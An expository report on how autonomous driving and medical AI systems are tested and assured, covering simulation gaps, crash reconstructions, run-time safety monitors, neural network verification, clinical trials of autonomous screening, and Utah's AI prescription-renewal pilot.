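Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same tests in simulation and in reality, using a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. They tried two driving systems. One used a neural network to steer directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path around them. On an easy layout, neither system failed in any kind of test. The results elsewhere were less consistent:

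| Driving system and setting | Failures in reality | In pure simulation | In mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

To find out why the depth-sensor system failed only in reality, the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs in both settings, which showed that the fault was in its perception, not its planning. The weakness had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was clean. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far when given the same throttle commands as the real one, but the researchers concluded that errors in perception mattered more than errors in movement.

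The model-car runs show that simulation errors can go in either direction. An engineer relying on simulation alone would have sent the camera system back for repairs it didn't need on the harder layout, then approved it for a room where it failed every time. A few runs with a model car cannot show how often a full-size simulator gives misleading results.

Waymo's check on its own simulator is more realistic but narrower. Before each new driverless launch, the company repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. The track tests can use only soft targets, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists, so the check does not cover collisions with other vehicles. Comparing totals can also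 hide errors that cancel out. For example, a simulator that produces three false collisions and misses two real ones still meets the collision condition.

A simulator may be good enough for one purpose but not another. For tests in simulated rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both the rain itself and its effect on perception, instead of relying on the rainfall setting. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the 2026 review used more than one kind of measure, out of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Even those 61 did not necessarily show which discrepancies would change a test's verdict.

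### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Real crashes can provide realistic scenarios. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. The study included the 72 that met its criteria, which excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. It then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, in 91 simulations.

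In 52 of these simulations, the software replaced the person whose unexpected action had started the crash, and it avoided every collision. In the other 39, it replaced the person who had to respond. It avoided 82% of those collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind, much as in the original crash.

Several design choices made the test fairer. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers timed the Waymo car's arrival so that it would collide if it took no evasive action. This meant it could not avoid the crash merely by driving more slowly than the original driver. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, although real drivers often brake or swerve.

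Scanlon and colleagues simulated only one version of most crashes and did not model uncertainty in the police evidence or in the software's performance. The software's perfect score for starting no crashes is less surprising than it looks, because keeping to the speed limit and stopping at red lights is enough to avoid some of these crashes.

The bigger problem is how the crashes were selected. In every case, human driving ended in a death, so almost any change of driver would improve the result. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's model of an attentive human also removed 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the responding driver in reconstructed fatal crashes. The sample excludes cases where a person avoided a crash that the software would have had. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the crashes they studied may not represent those a widely deployed driverless system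 would have, and that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of its effect on safety.

### The scenarios nobody listed

No method can confirm that a list of scenarios is complete. Waymo tested its list for San Francisco and Phoenix against 419 events from supervised road tests. In each event, a test driver had taken over from the software, and a simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed. The list had no matching scenario for 106 of the events (25%), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

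Waymo added the missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues stress that most events were already on the list, but a quarter of the dangerous events were new to a company with more than ten years of road-testing experience. To find out how many scenarios are still missing, Waymo would need to compare the longer list with a new batch of events.

Scenarios missing from a test list can account for much of the remaining risk even if they are rare, because developers fix the failures they find in the listed ones. Suppose a list covers 99% of the emergencies a car meets, and the car crashes in one in 1,000 of those. If it crashes in one in five of the remaining 1%, these unlisted emergencies cause about two-thirds of all crashes, and those crashes would still happen even if the car handled every listed emergency perfectly.

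This also explains why a count of scenarios is a poor measure of coverage. Draft United Nations guidance on automated driving suggests judging coverage by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules together. A footnote says that none of these is enough alone, according to a 2026 summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for the "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness, such as low sun behind a pedestrian. Finding one moves a scenario from unknown and hazardous to known and hazardous, and fixing the weakness makes the scenario known and safe.

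The standard also requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, including the risk from hazards they haven't found. Searching for new hazards helps reduce that risk, but developers may find nothing only because they looked in the wrong places. Testing under ordinary conditions gives a less biased estimate of how often unknown hazards occur, but for the rarest ones it requires the enormous mileages that simulation was meant to avoid.

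Researchers have begun using AI agents to suggest scenarios that people might miss. Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs on a laptop. One language model writes scenarios, another criticises them, and the first revises them before a simulator runs them. The system then writes similar scenarios if the machine being tested did badly, or different ones if it did well.

Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 AI-written scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones, running each scenario 50 times. The robot succeeded less often in the AI-written scenarios than in either random set. In one of the hardest, with obstacles crowded around its starting point, it had 89 collisions in 50 runs. The models had already thinned out those obstacles to reduce crashes, which works against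 the purpose of a stress test.

The advantage was uneven, because the robot's typical score was higher in the AI-written scenarios but the worst scores were more extreme. That may suit a search for rare failures, but it means the average result cannot be used to estimate ordinary performance. The system could also vary only the tiles and a few stationary obstacles. A language model cannot add a wet floor or a person walking across the room if the scenario format has no way to describe them.

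### Patients on paper

The medical counterpart of a scenario test is a written patient case. A doctor describes a patient, for example a young man with a sudden, severe headache, and decides the correct diagnosis or advice in advance. A language model reads the case, and graders compare its answer with the doctor's. Testers can change the patient's age, symptoms or history one at a time, and can include emergencies a clinic might see only once a year.

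But a written case states the relevant facts clearly, much as the researchers with the model car supplied the exact positions of its obstacles. A real patient may forget a symptom, describe it badly or not realise that it matters.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) compared how well language models assess medical cases on their own with how well people do when using them. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to act out written cases and decide what was wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. When the models received the cases directly, they identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time and recommended the right level of care 56% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant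 condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%, which was no better than the people using their normal sources.

Two other common tests, medical exam questions and conversations in which another language model played the patient, poorly predicted how people would do with the models' help. Simulated patients, like simulated pedestrians, are attractive because they are cheap and nobody gets hurt, but they may describe their symptoms more helpfully than real people do.

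The participants were not ill. They also made the final decisions themselves, so the study did not test an autonomous system. The models were older, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for information they have left out. A high score on written cases cannot show this, because those cases already include the information a model would have to ask for.

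## Mathematical proof and automatic safeguards during operation

A test checks one situation at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover every situation within stated limits. Engineers already prove properties of conventional safety software. Proving useful properties of learned software is much harder, so many designers leave the learned part unproven and let a simpler component, whose properties they can prove, override it.

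### Why trust should rest on the simple parts

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing alone would take far too long to show that aircraft meet the failure rates people expect. Regulators still approve airliners, and the safety record has justified their decisions. The regulators' confidence comes mostly from understanding the design. Engineers study how each critical component works and remove the hazards they find, until they have good reason to think that few or no faults remain. Testing then only has to support that confidence.

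Nobody can yet understand a neural network this way, so Bloomfield and Rushby want designers to expect the learned component to fail sometimes and to build the rest of the system to handle those failures. A guard, their term for a run-time monitor, checks the learned component during operation.

Redundant programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, but a guard with no faults avoids this problem because it never fails. Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command on one occasion in 10,000, and engineers put the chance that the guard contains any fault at 1%. Assuming that faulty guards don't tend to come with unusually bad controllers, the chance of an accident on a given occasion would be 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, even if a faulty guard failed every time. The 1% is a judgement that people can defend for a short program they have read in full, but could hardly defend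 for a large neural network.

### How a run-time monitor works

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed to try out new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

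1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the system a moment later if the command goes ahead.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller's command replaces it.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, in which *x* is the current state, φ(*x*) is the predicted next state and *C* is the set of safe states. The system uses the complex controller's command when φ(*x*) is in *C*, and the backup command when it isn't. *C* has to exclude every state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as a car heading towards a wall one metre away at 45 miles per hour, because no controller could stop it in time.

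For example, suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The designers add a margin of 2 metres, so the car needs a gap of 52 metres at this speed. The monitor runs ten times a second, and the car covers 2 metres between checks.

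| Gap now | Proposed command | Gap at next check | Gap needed by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Hold speed | 58 m | 52 m | Command goes through |
| 55 m | Hold speed | 53 m | 52 m | Command goes through |
| 55 m | Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 53.0 m | 53.4 m | Monitor brakes |
| 53 m | Hold speed | 51 m | 52 m | Monitor brakes |

In the last row, the car stops 3 metres short of the lorry. The proof uses only school physics and holds for any complex controller, whatever commands it gives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting what the learned controller may do, rather than verifying the controller itself.

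The proof holds only if its assumptions are true, though. On ice, the same brakes might slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. A car that started braking 53 metres away would hit the lorry at about 30 miles per hour. The designers could assume ice at all times, but the car would then need a gap of 92 metres on dry roads too and would brake constantly in ordinary traffic. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for limits that engineers calculate in advance. Such limits take little computation to check, but restrictive ones make the system overcautious.

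Moving traffic requires a more elaborate check. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor calculates all the positions the car could reach. It switches to the safety controller if any of these positions overlap with an obstacle or with positions another vehicle could reach. Such a system also needs a rule for returning control to the original controller. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) switches back once the system is safe and stable.

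The backup doesn't always need its own proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that store the most recent safe trajectory and can return to it at any time. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that run-time checks can keep a system safe even if nobody has verified either controller. In their simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

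False alarms are a constant problem because monitors run so often. A monitor that checks a car's safety ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, the car will brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours. If the car needs emergency braking only once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 360 false stops for each necessary one, and a driver behind may not expect any of them.

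### Automatic recovery in aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works much like a Simplex monitor, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it recovered now and acts when that path is about to meet the ground.

Fighter Sweep, an aviation blog, describes a rescue in which a student pilot was in a 55-degree dive while an instructor repeatedly called for a recovery. The aircraft dropped from 10,800 to 8,760 feet in just under two seconds before the system pulled it up. At that rate, the aircraft would have hit the ground in less than nine seconds.

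*Auto GCAS*, an undated account by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an Air Force Research Laboratory article, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The system therefore addresses the main cause of these deaths, and the rescue of an unconscious pilot is convincing evidence that it can work. But a count of rescues leaves out any cases in which the system should have acted and didn't, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

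The count also leaves out nuisance activations, in which the system pulls up when the pilot is in no danger, and Lockheed Martin gives no figure for them. An unwanted pull-up can itself be dangerous, and pilots who experience too many may switch the system off. Having the system wait until the last instant helps avoid unwanted pull-ups but leaves less room for error. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) notes that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so an error in either could use up that margin.

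Garmin's Autoland takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can't continue. It starts automatically or when anyone on board presses a button, then picks an airport, radios air traffic control and lands. *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, from the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT News, cites Garmin as saying that the system's first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft 200 carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland took over and landed it safely at an airport near Denver.

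The pilots were conscious, however. According to the operator's statement in SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, they put on oxygen masks, chose to leave Autoland on and were ready to take back control if it malfunctioned. They were supervising the system ("on the loop"), so the landing didn't test it with an incapacitated pilot.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but the Colorado landing was still its only recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). After *n* successes in *n* attempts, an assessor with no prior knowledge would put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only two in three after one landing. Any greater confidence has to come from Autoland's design, testing and certification. Autoland can still be worth having at a modest success rate, because the alternative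 may be an aircraft with nobody able to fly it.

### The monitor's picture of the world

The main objection to run-time monitors is that they need accurate information about the world. The F-16 system can get this from GPS and a stored map because the terrain is fixed. A drone that must stay inside a given block of airspace can likewise use an ordinary navigation system to detect when it is about to leave. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded" because their guards don't depend on machine learning.

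A self-driving car can check its braking distance with simple physics, but it usually needs machine learning to detect pedestrians. If the monitor uses the same perception software as the main controller, both will miss any pedestrian the software fails to detect, and even a correct braking calculation won't account for that person.

Perception can also fail after the sensors have detected something. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar and lidar, a laser sensor, had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. But the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" or "unknown", and never correctly predicted where she was going.

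One reply is to give the monitor a simpler job. It may only need to detect that something solid is in the way, without identifying it as a bicycle or a bin. Many ordinary cars already have emergency braking that could serve as this monitor, though some versions also use machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, many of which would not be covered by braking for objects straight ahead.

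A car can do little in the last second before an accident except brake or swerve, so it needs far fewer emergency responses than there are causes of accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby think a set of simple guards might be acceptable if engineers could show that together they always trigger a suitable response. But such guards act late and abruptly, and the main controller has to avoid even safe manoeuvres that would set them off. Guards with learned perception could act earlier and more smoothly, but nobody knows how to assure them to the same standard.

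Sometimes designers can change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that doesn't need sophisticated perception because it runs on its own isolated track. This may be the safest option where possible, but it doesn't work for a taxi that has to share the street with other traffic.

### What researchers can prove about neural networks

If a monitor relies on a neural network for perception, its designers would like a proof that the network is correct. In an early example from 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a method called Reluplex and used it to check the networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice to pilots or drones. One property they checked was that the network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every position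 and speed in the stated range, while even a million tests would cover only some of them.

The 45 ACAS Xu networks each have five inputs and 300 neurons of a common type called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once we know which neurons are passing numbers on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The Reluplex paper showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). A method guaranteed to reach an answer may therefore need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

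Modern tools first try to avoid checking the combinations by calculating bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One neuron computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, another computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the output is their sum. Each neuron's value lies between −2 and 2, so a crude method bounds the output between −4 and 4. A better method tracks how each value depends on the inputs, so *x*₂ cancels out and the output is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

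If the safety limit is 3, the crude method can't establish whether the network is safe, but the better one proves that it is. When the better bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being on or off. It calculates tighter bounds for each case and keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The annual contest for neural network verification tools now allows 116 seconds for each check (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

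Researchers can now prove some properties of much larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million parameters (the numbers set by training). The proof concerned local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of a particular image can change the network's answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also describes problems that contest organisers set on larger networks. The table gives examples of these problems, which the tools did not necessarily solve.

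| Network in the 2026 contest | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | Flight is stable from any state in a given region |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice meets a stated rule over a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label stays the same under small changes to an image |
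| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how useful a proof about it would be. The drone property concerns safe flight, although the contest only approximates the drone's physics. Each property for the largest network concerns small changes to a single photograph. The transformers, a type of network now common in AI, are tiny and classify only about 60% of images correctly. The contest's object detector is also a cut-down model, which works on images 52 pixels wide.

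Robustness is also different from accuracy, since a network can give the same wrong answer for every slight variation of an image. One traffic-sign network in the contest was 96% accurate on German signs but 82% on Chinese ones, and a robustness proof for a German sign would not reveal the drop. Bloomfield and Rushby add that methods for guaranteeing robustness had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car. More fundamentally, a proof of correct perception needs a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has.

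The proof tools can have bugs too. The contest gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes problems with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof for one of them is probably faulty. The developers of the tool that placed second in 2026 had built it mostly with an AI coding assistant. A high score is reassuring, but an engineer who relies on a tool for a life-critical system still needs a separate reason to trust each proof.

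### Diverse sensors and abstention

Since nobody can yet prove that perception is correct, designers look for ways to make its errors less dangerous. One way is to combine sensors that work differently, such as a camera and radar, which is less affected by darkness. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each misses one obstacle in 100 and reports a false obstacle on one empty stretch of road in 1,000. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only one obstacle in 10,000 but brakes falsely on about two empty stretches in 1,000. If it brakes only when both do, it brakes falsely on one empty stretch in a million but misses about two obstacles in 100.

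Real sensor errors, like errors in redundant programs, are rarely independent, so the gain will probably be smaller. The gain also depends on how the software combines the sensors' data. The Uber car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software combined their data badly.

Many medical decisions have no simple safety limit comparable to a vehicle's braking distance. A monitor can stop prescription software from exceeding a maximum dose or combining two drugs known to interact, but no such limit can determine whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour. A monitor able to judge that would itself be a diagnostic system, with the same need for evidence. Sending every patient to a specialist would be a safe rule, but it would make the software pointless.

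Abstention is a compromise in which the software answers only when it is confident enough and passes other cases to a person. Suppose it reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. If 15 of those errors are among the 100 scans it is least sure about, abstaining on those 100 leaves five errors in the remaining 900. The software's error rate falls from 2% to about 0.6%, and a doctor has 100 scans to read instead of 1,000.

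This works only if the software tends to report low confidence when it is wrong. Like other fallbacks, it may fail after a distribution shift, because a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer about an image unlike any in its training data. It also suits a clinic better than a car in moving traffic, because a clinic can usually book another appointment, whereas stopping a car in traffic has itself caused harm.

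Abstention can also make test results look better than they are. If the software sets aside the patients who are hardest to diagnose and a study measures accuracy only on the others, the figure is a poor guide to how the software would do in a clinic where those patients still need an answer. Someone judging the result needs to know how many patients the software set aside and how many of them had the disease.

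## Clinical studies of AI that decides without a clinician

Clinical studies test medical software on real patients, who forget symptoms and blink during eye photographs. Many of these studies test AI that advises a clinician, who makes the decision, so the results reflect the combined performance of the two. Researchers can't simply subtract the clinician's contribution, because seeing the AI's output may change how the clinician reads a scan.

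A study of autonomous AI has to score the software's output without a clinician's corrections. Eye screening has the longest record of such studies.

### The IDx-DR trial

Trials of later products have largely copied the trial of IDx-DR, the retinal screening software that the FDA authorised in 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The paper lists IDx, the company that made the software, among its authors' affiliations.

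Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The software then reported that the patient did or did not have more than mild retinopathy, or rejected the pictures as too poor to read. Expert photographers took a second set of images covering more than twice as much of the retina. An independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded the second set, and the study treated its grades as the correct answers.

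The company locked the software before the trial, so nobody could adjust it along the way. The researchers also set their targets in advance: a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. The main analysis covered 819 people:

| Reading centre's grade | Software reported disease | Software reported none |
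|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 |

The raw counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra people at high risk, and after adjusting for this, the official figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. Both beat their targets, although the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%.

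Most of the 25 people the software missed had less advanced disease. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When the researchers added a scan that reveals swelling inside the retina, the count rose to 51, and the software had caught 47 of them.

The chance that a negative result is wrong depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, 25 of the 581 negative results were wrong, or about 4%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, about 1.5% of negative results would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity.

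The main analysis left out 81 of the 900 people. Eight didn't complete the trial, and another 40 had no usable grade from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The software rejected the photographs of the remaining 33. Ten of those people had the disease, so a clinic shouldn't take a rejected photograph as a sign that the patient doesn't have it.

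Ophthalmologists also miss cases. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, they caught 33%, 34% or 73% of cases when examining the eye directly. Those studies tested different patients, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that 87% is respectable.

A specialist may notice other diseases, though. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. This was consistent with its specification, which covers only diabetic eye disease, but a patient could easily take the result to mean their eyes are healthy.

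An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% in the trial partly to less skilled photographers and a less selective sample of patients. The trial also used a tougher standard than the laboratory test, in which experts had graded the same flat images as the software. Some of the cases missed in the trial may therefore not have been visible in the software's photographs, though missing them is still a problem for the patient.

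### Eye screening since 2018

Other companies have since run similar trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three prospective studies of a competing product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Several of the authors work for the company that makes AEYE-DS.

Researchers in England tested another system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive visits to the national screening programme. According to the review in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, EyeArt detected 95.7% of cases that needed referral. That is higher than IDx-DR's figure, but the two studies used different patients, photographs and reference standards, so they don't show which product is better.

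The main benefit of autonomous screening may be that it reaches more patients, rather than that it is more accurate. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Suppose 100 patients in a practice have retinopathy. If half of them visit a specialist who never misses a case, the specialist finds 50 cases. Software that catches 87% of cases but examines everyone during a routine appointment finds 87.

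The randomised ACCESS trial, reported by Wolf and colleagues, tested whether autonomous screening leads more young people with diabetes to complete an eye examination. All of those offered it did, compared with 22% of those given a referral to an eye specialist and educational material. This is strong evidence that convenience matters. But the trial measured completed examinations, which protect sight only if patients found to have the disease then get treatment.

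### Insulin pumps and normal chest X-rays

Automated insulin delivery systems make riskier decisions than eye-screening systems, and make them day and night. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death. The wearer can intervene, but not easily while asleep.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to a closed-loop system, which adjusts insulin automatically, and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The closed-loop group's glucose was in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Wearers still had to tell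 the system about meals, so it didn't manage their diabetes entirely alone.

This trial is more informative than a comparison with expert opinion because it measured patients' blood sugar. It is weaker evidence about rare emergencies. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, and one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The automated group had about 56 patient-years of use, so the zero-failure bound rules out only a rate above about one severe episode of low blood sugar in 19 patient-years.

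Developers have proposed a more limited kind of autonomy for chest X-rays, in which the software reports only those it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested a commercial product on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had judged 1,100 of them abnormal and 429 normal.

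The software wrongly passed ten abnormal X-rays as normal, so its sensitivity was 99.1%. The hospitals' original reports had flagged 72% of the abnormal X-rays. However, the software achieved this sensitivity by rarely classifying an X-ray as normal, and it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. Of the 130 patients who would have received an automatic "normal" report, about one in 13 had something abnormal. Only one of the ten errors involved a finding that the researchers classed as critical. Whether these errors are acceptable in exchange for sparing radiologists 8% of their chest X-rays depends on what happens to patients afterwards, which a study of stored images can't show.

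### The Utah prescription pilot

Utah let Doctronic's system begin handling patients' prescriptions and is gathering evidence about its renewal decisions during the pilot, whereas the IDx-DR trial gathered evidence before deployment. The state and the company signed the contract in October 2025, and it appears in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

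A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a database for more recent prescriptions and refers the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and whether they have had side effects, and asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Complicated cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one. Patients cannot renew indefinitely without seeing a clinician.

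Under the contract, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review renewals after they reach the pharmacy, and then they review 5% to 10% of all renewals each month. The contract lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often the doctors agree, but doesn't set a passing score.

The first phase is short for such a varied task. The approved list had about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one prescription each would average little more than one patient per drug. If none of the 250 prescriptions had a dangerous error, that would show only that the rate of such errors was probably below 1.2%, averaged over the drugs those patients took. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives a different rule that would be a better test, with doctors checking 250 prescriptions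 in each class of drug.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

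The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the news agency AP the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that at a board meeting in March, Smith had feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

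The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) listed the safeguards and noted that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. Its main reason was that a doctor was still checking every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That is a good answer to the fear of immediate harm, but it doesn't justify the later phases, because the pilot is meant to find out whether the system can work without that check.

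Doctronic defends its software by pointing to what happens without it. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking the drug. The company also says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, a consistent set of questions could catch problems that a busy doctor would miss. The board compared the software with a careful reassessment, which is the right comparison only for patients who would otherwise get one.

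A related dispute is whether to require that the system see a patient's existing health record, which could reveal an ulcer that the patient forgot to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits of this requirement against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

### What 99.2% agreement means

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study comparing its AI with human clinicians on 500 telehealth consultations. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. The state later cited a figure of more than 99%, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Company scientists wrote the study, and AP reported in July 2026 that it had not been independently reviewed.

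An agreement rate of 99.2% means four disagreements in 500 cases. With so few disagreements, the 95% interval for the true disagreement rate runs from about 0.2% to 2%, or about 200 to 2,000 disagreements per 100,000 similar consultations.

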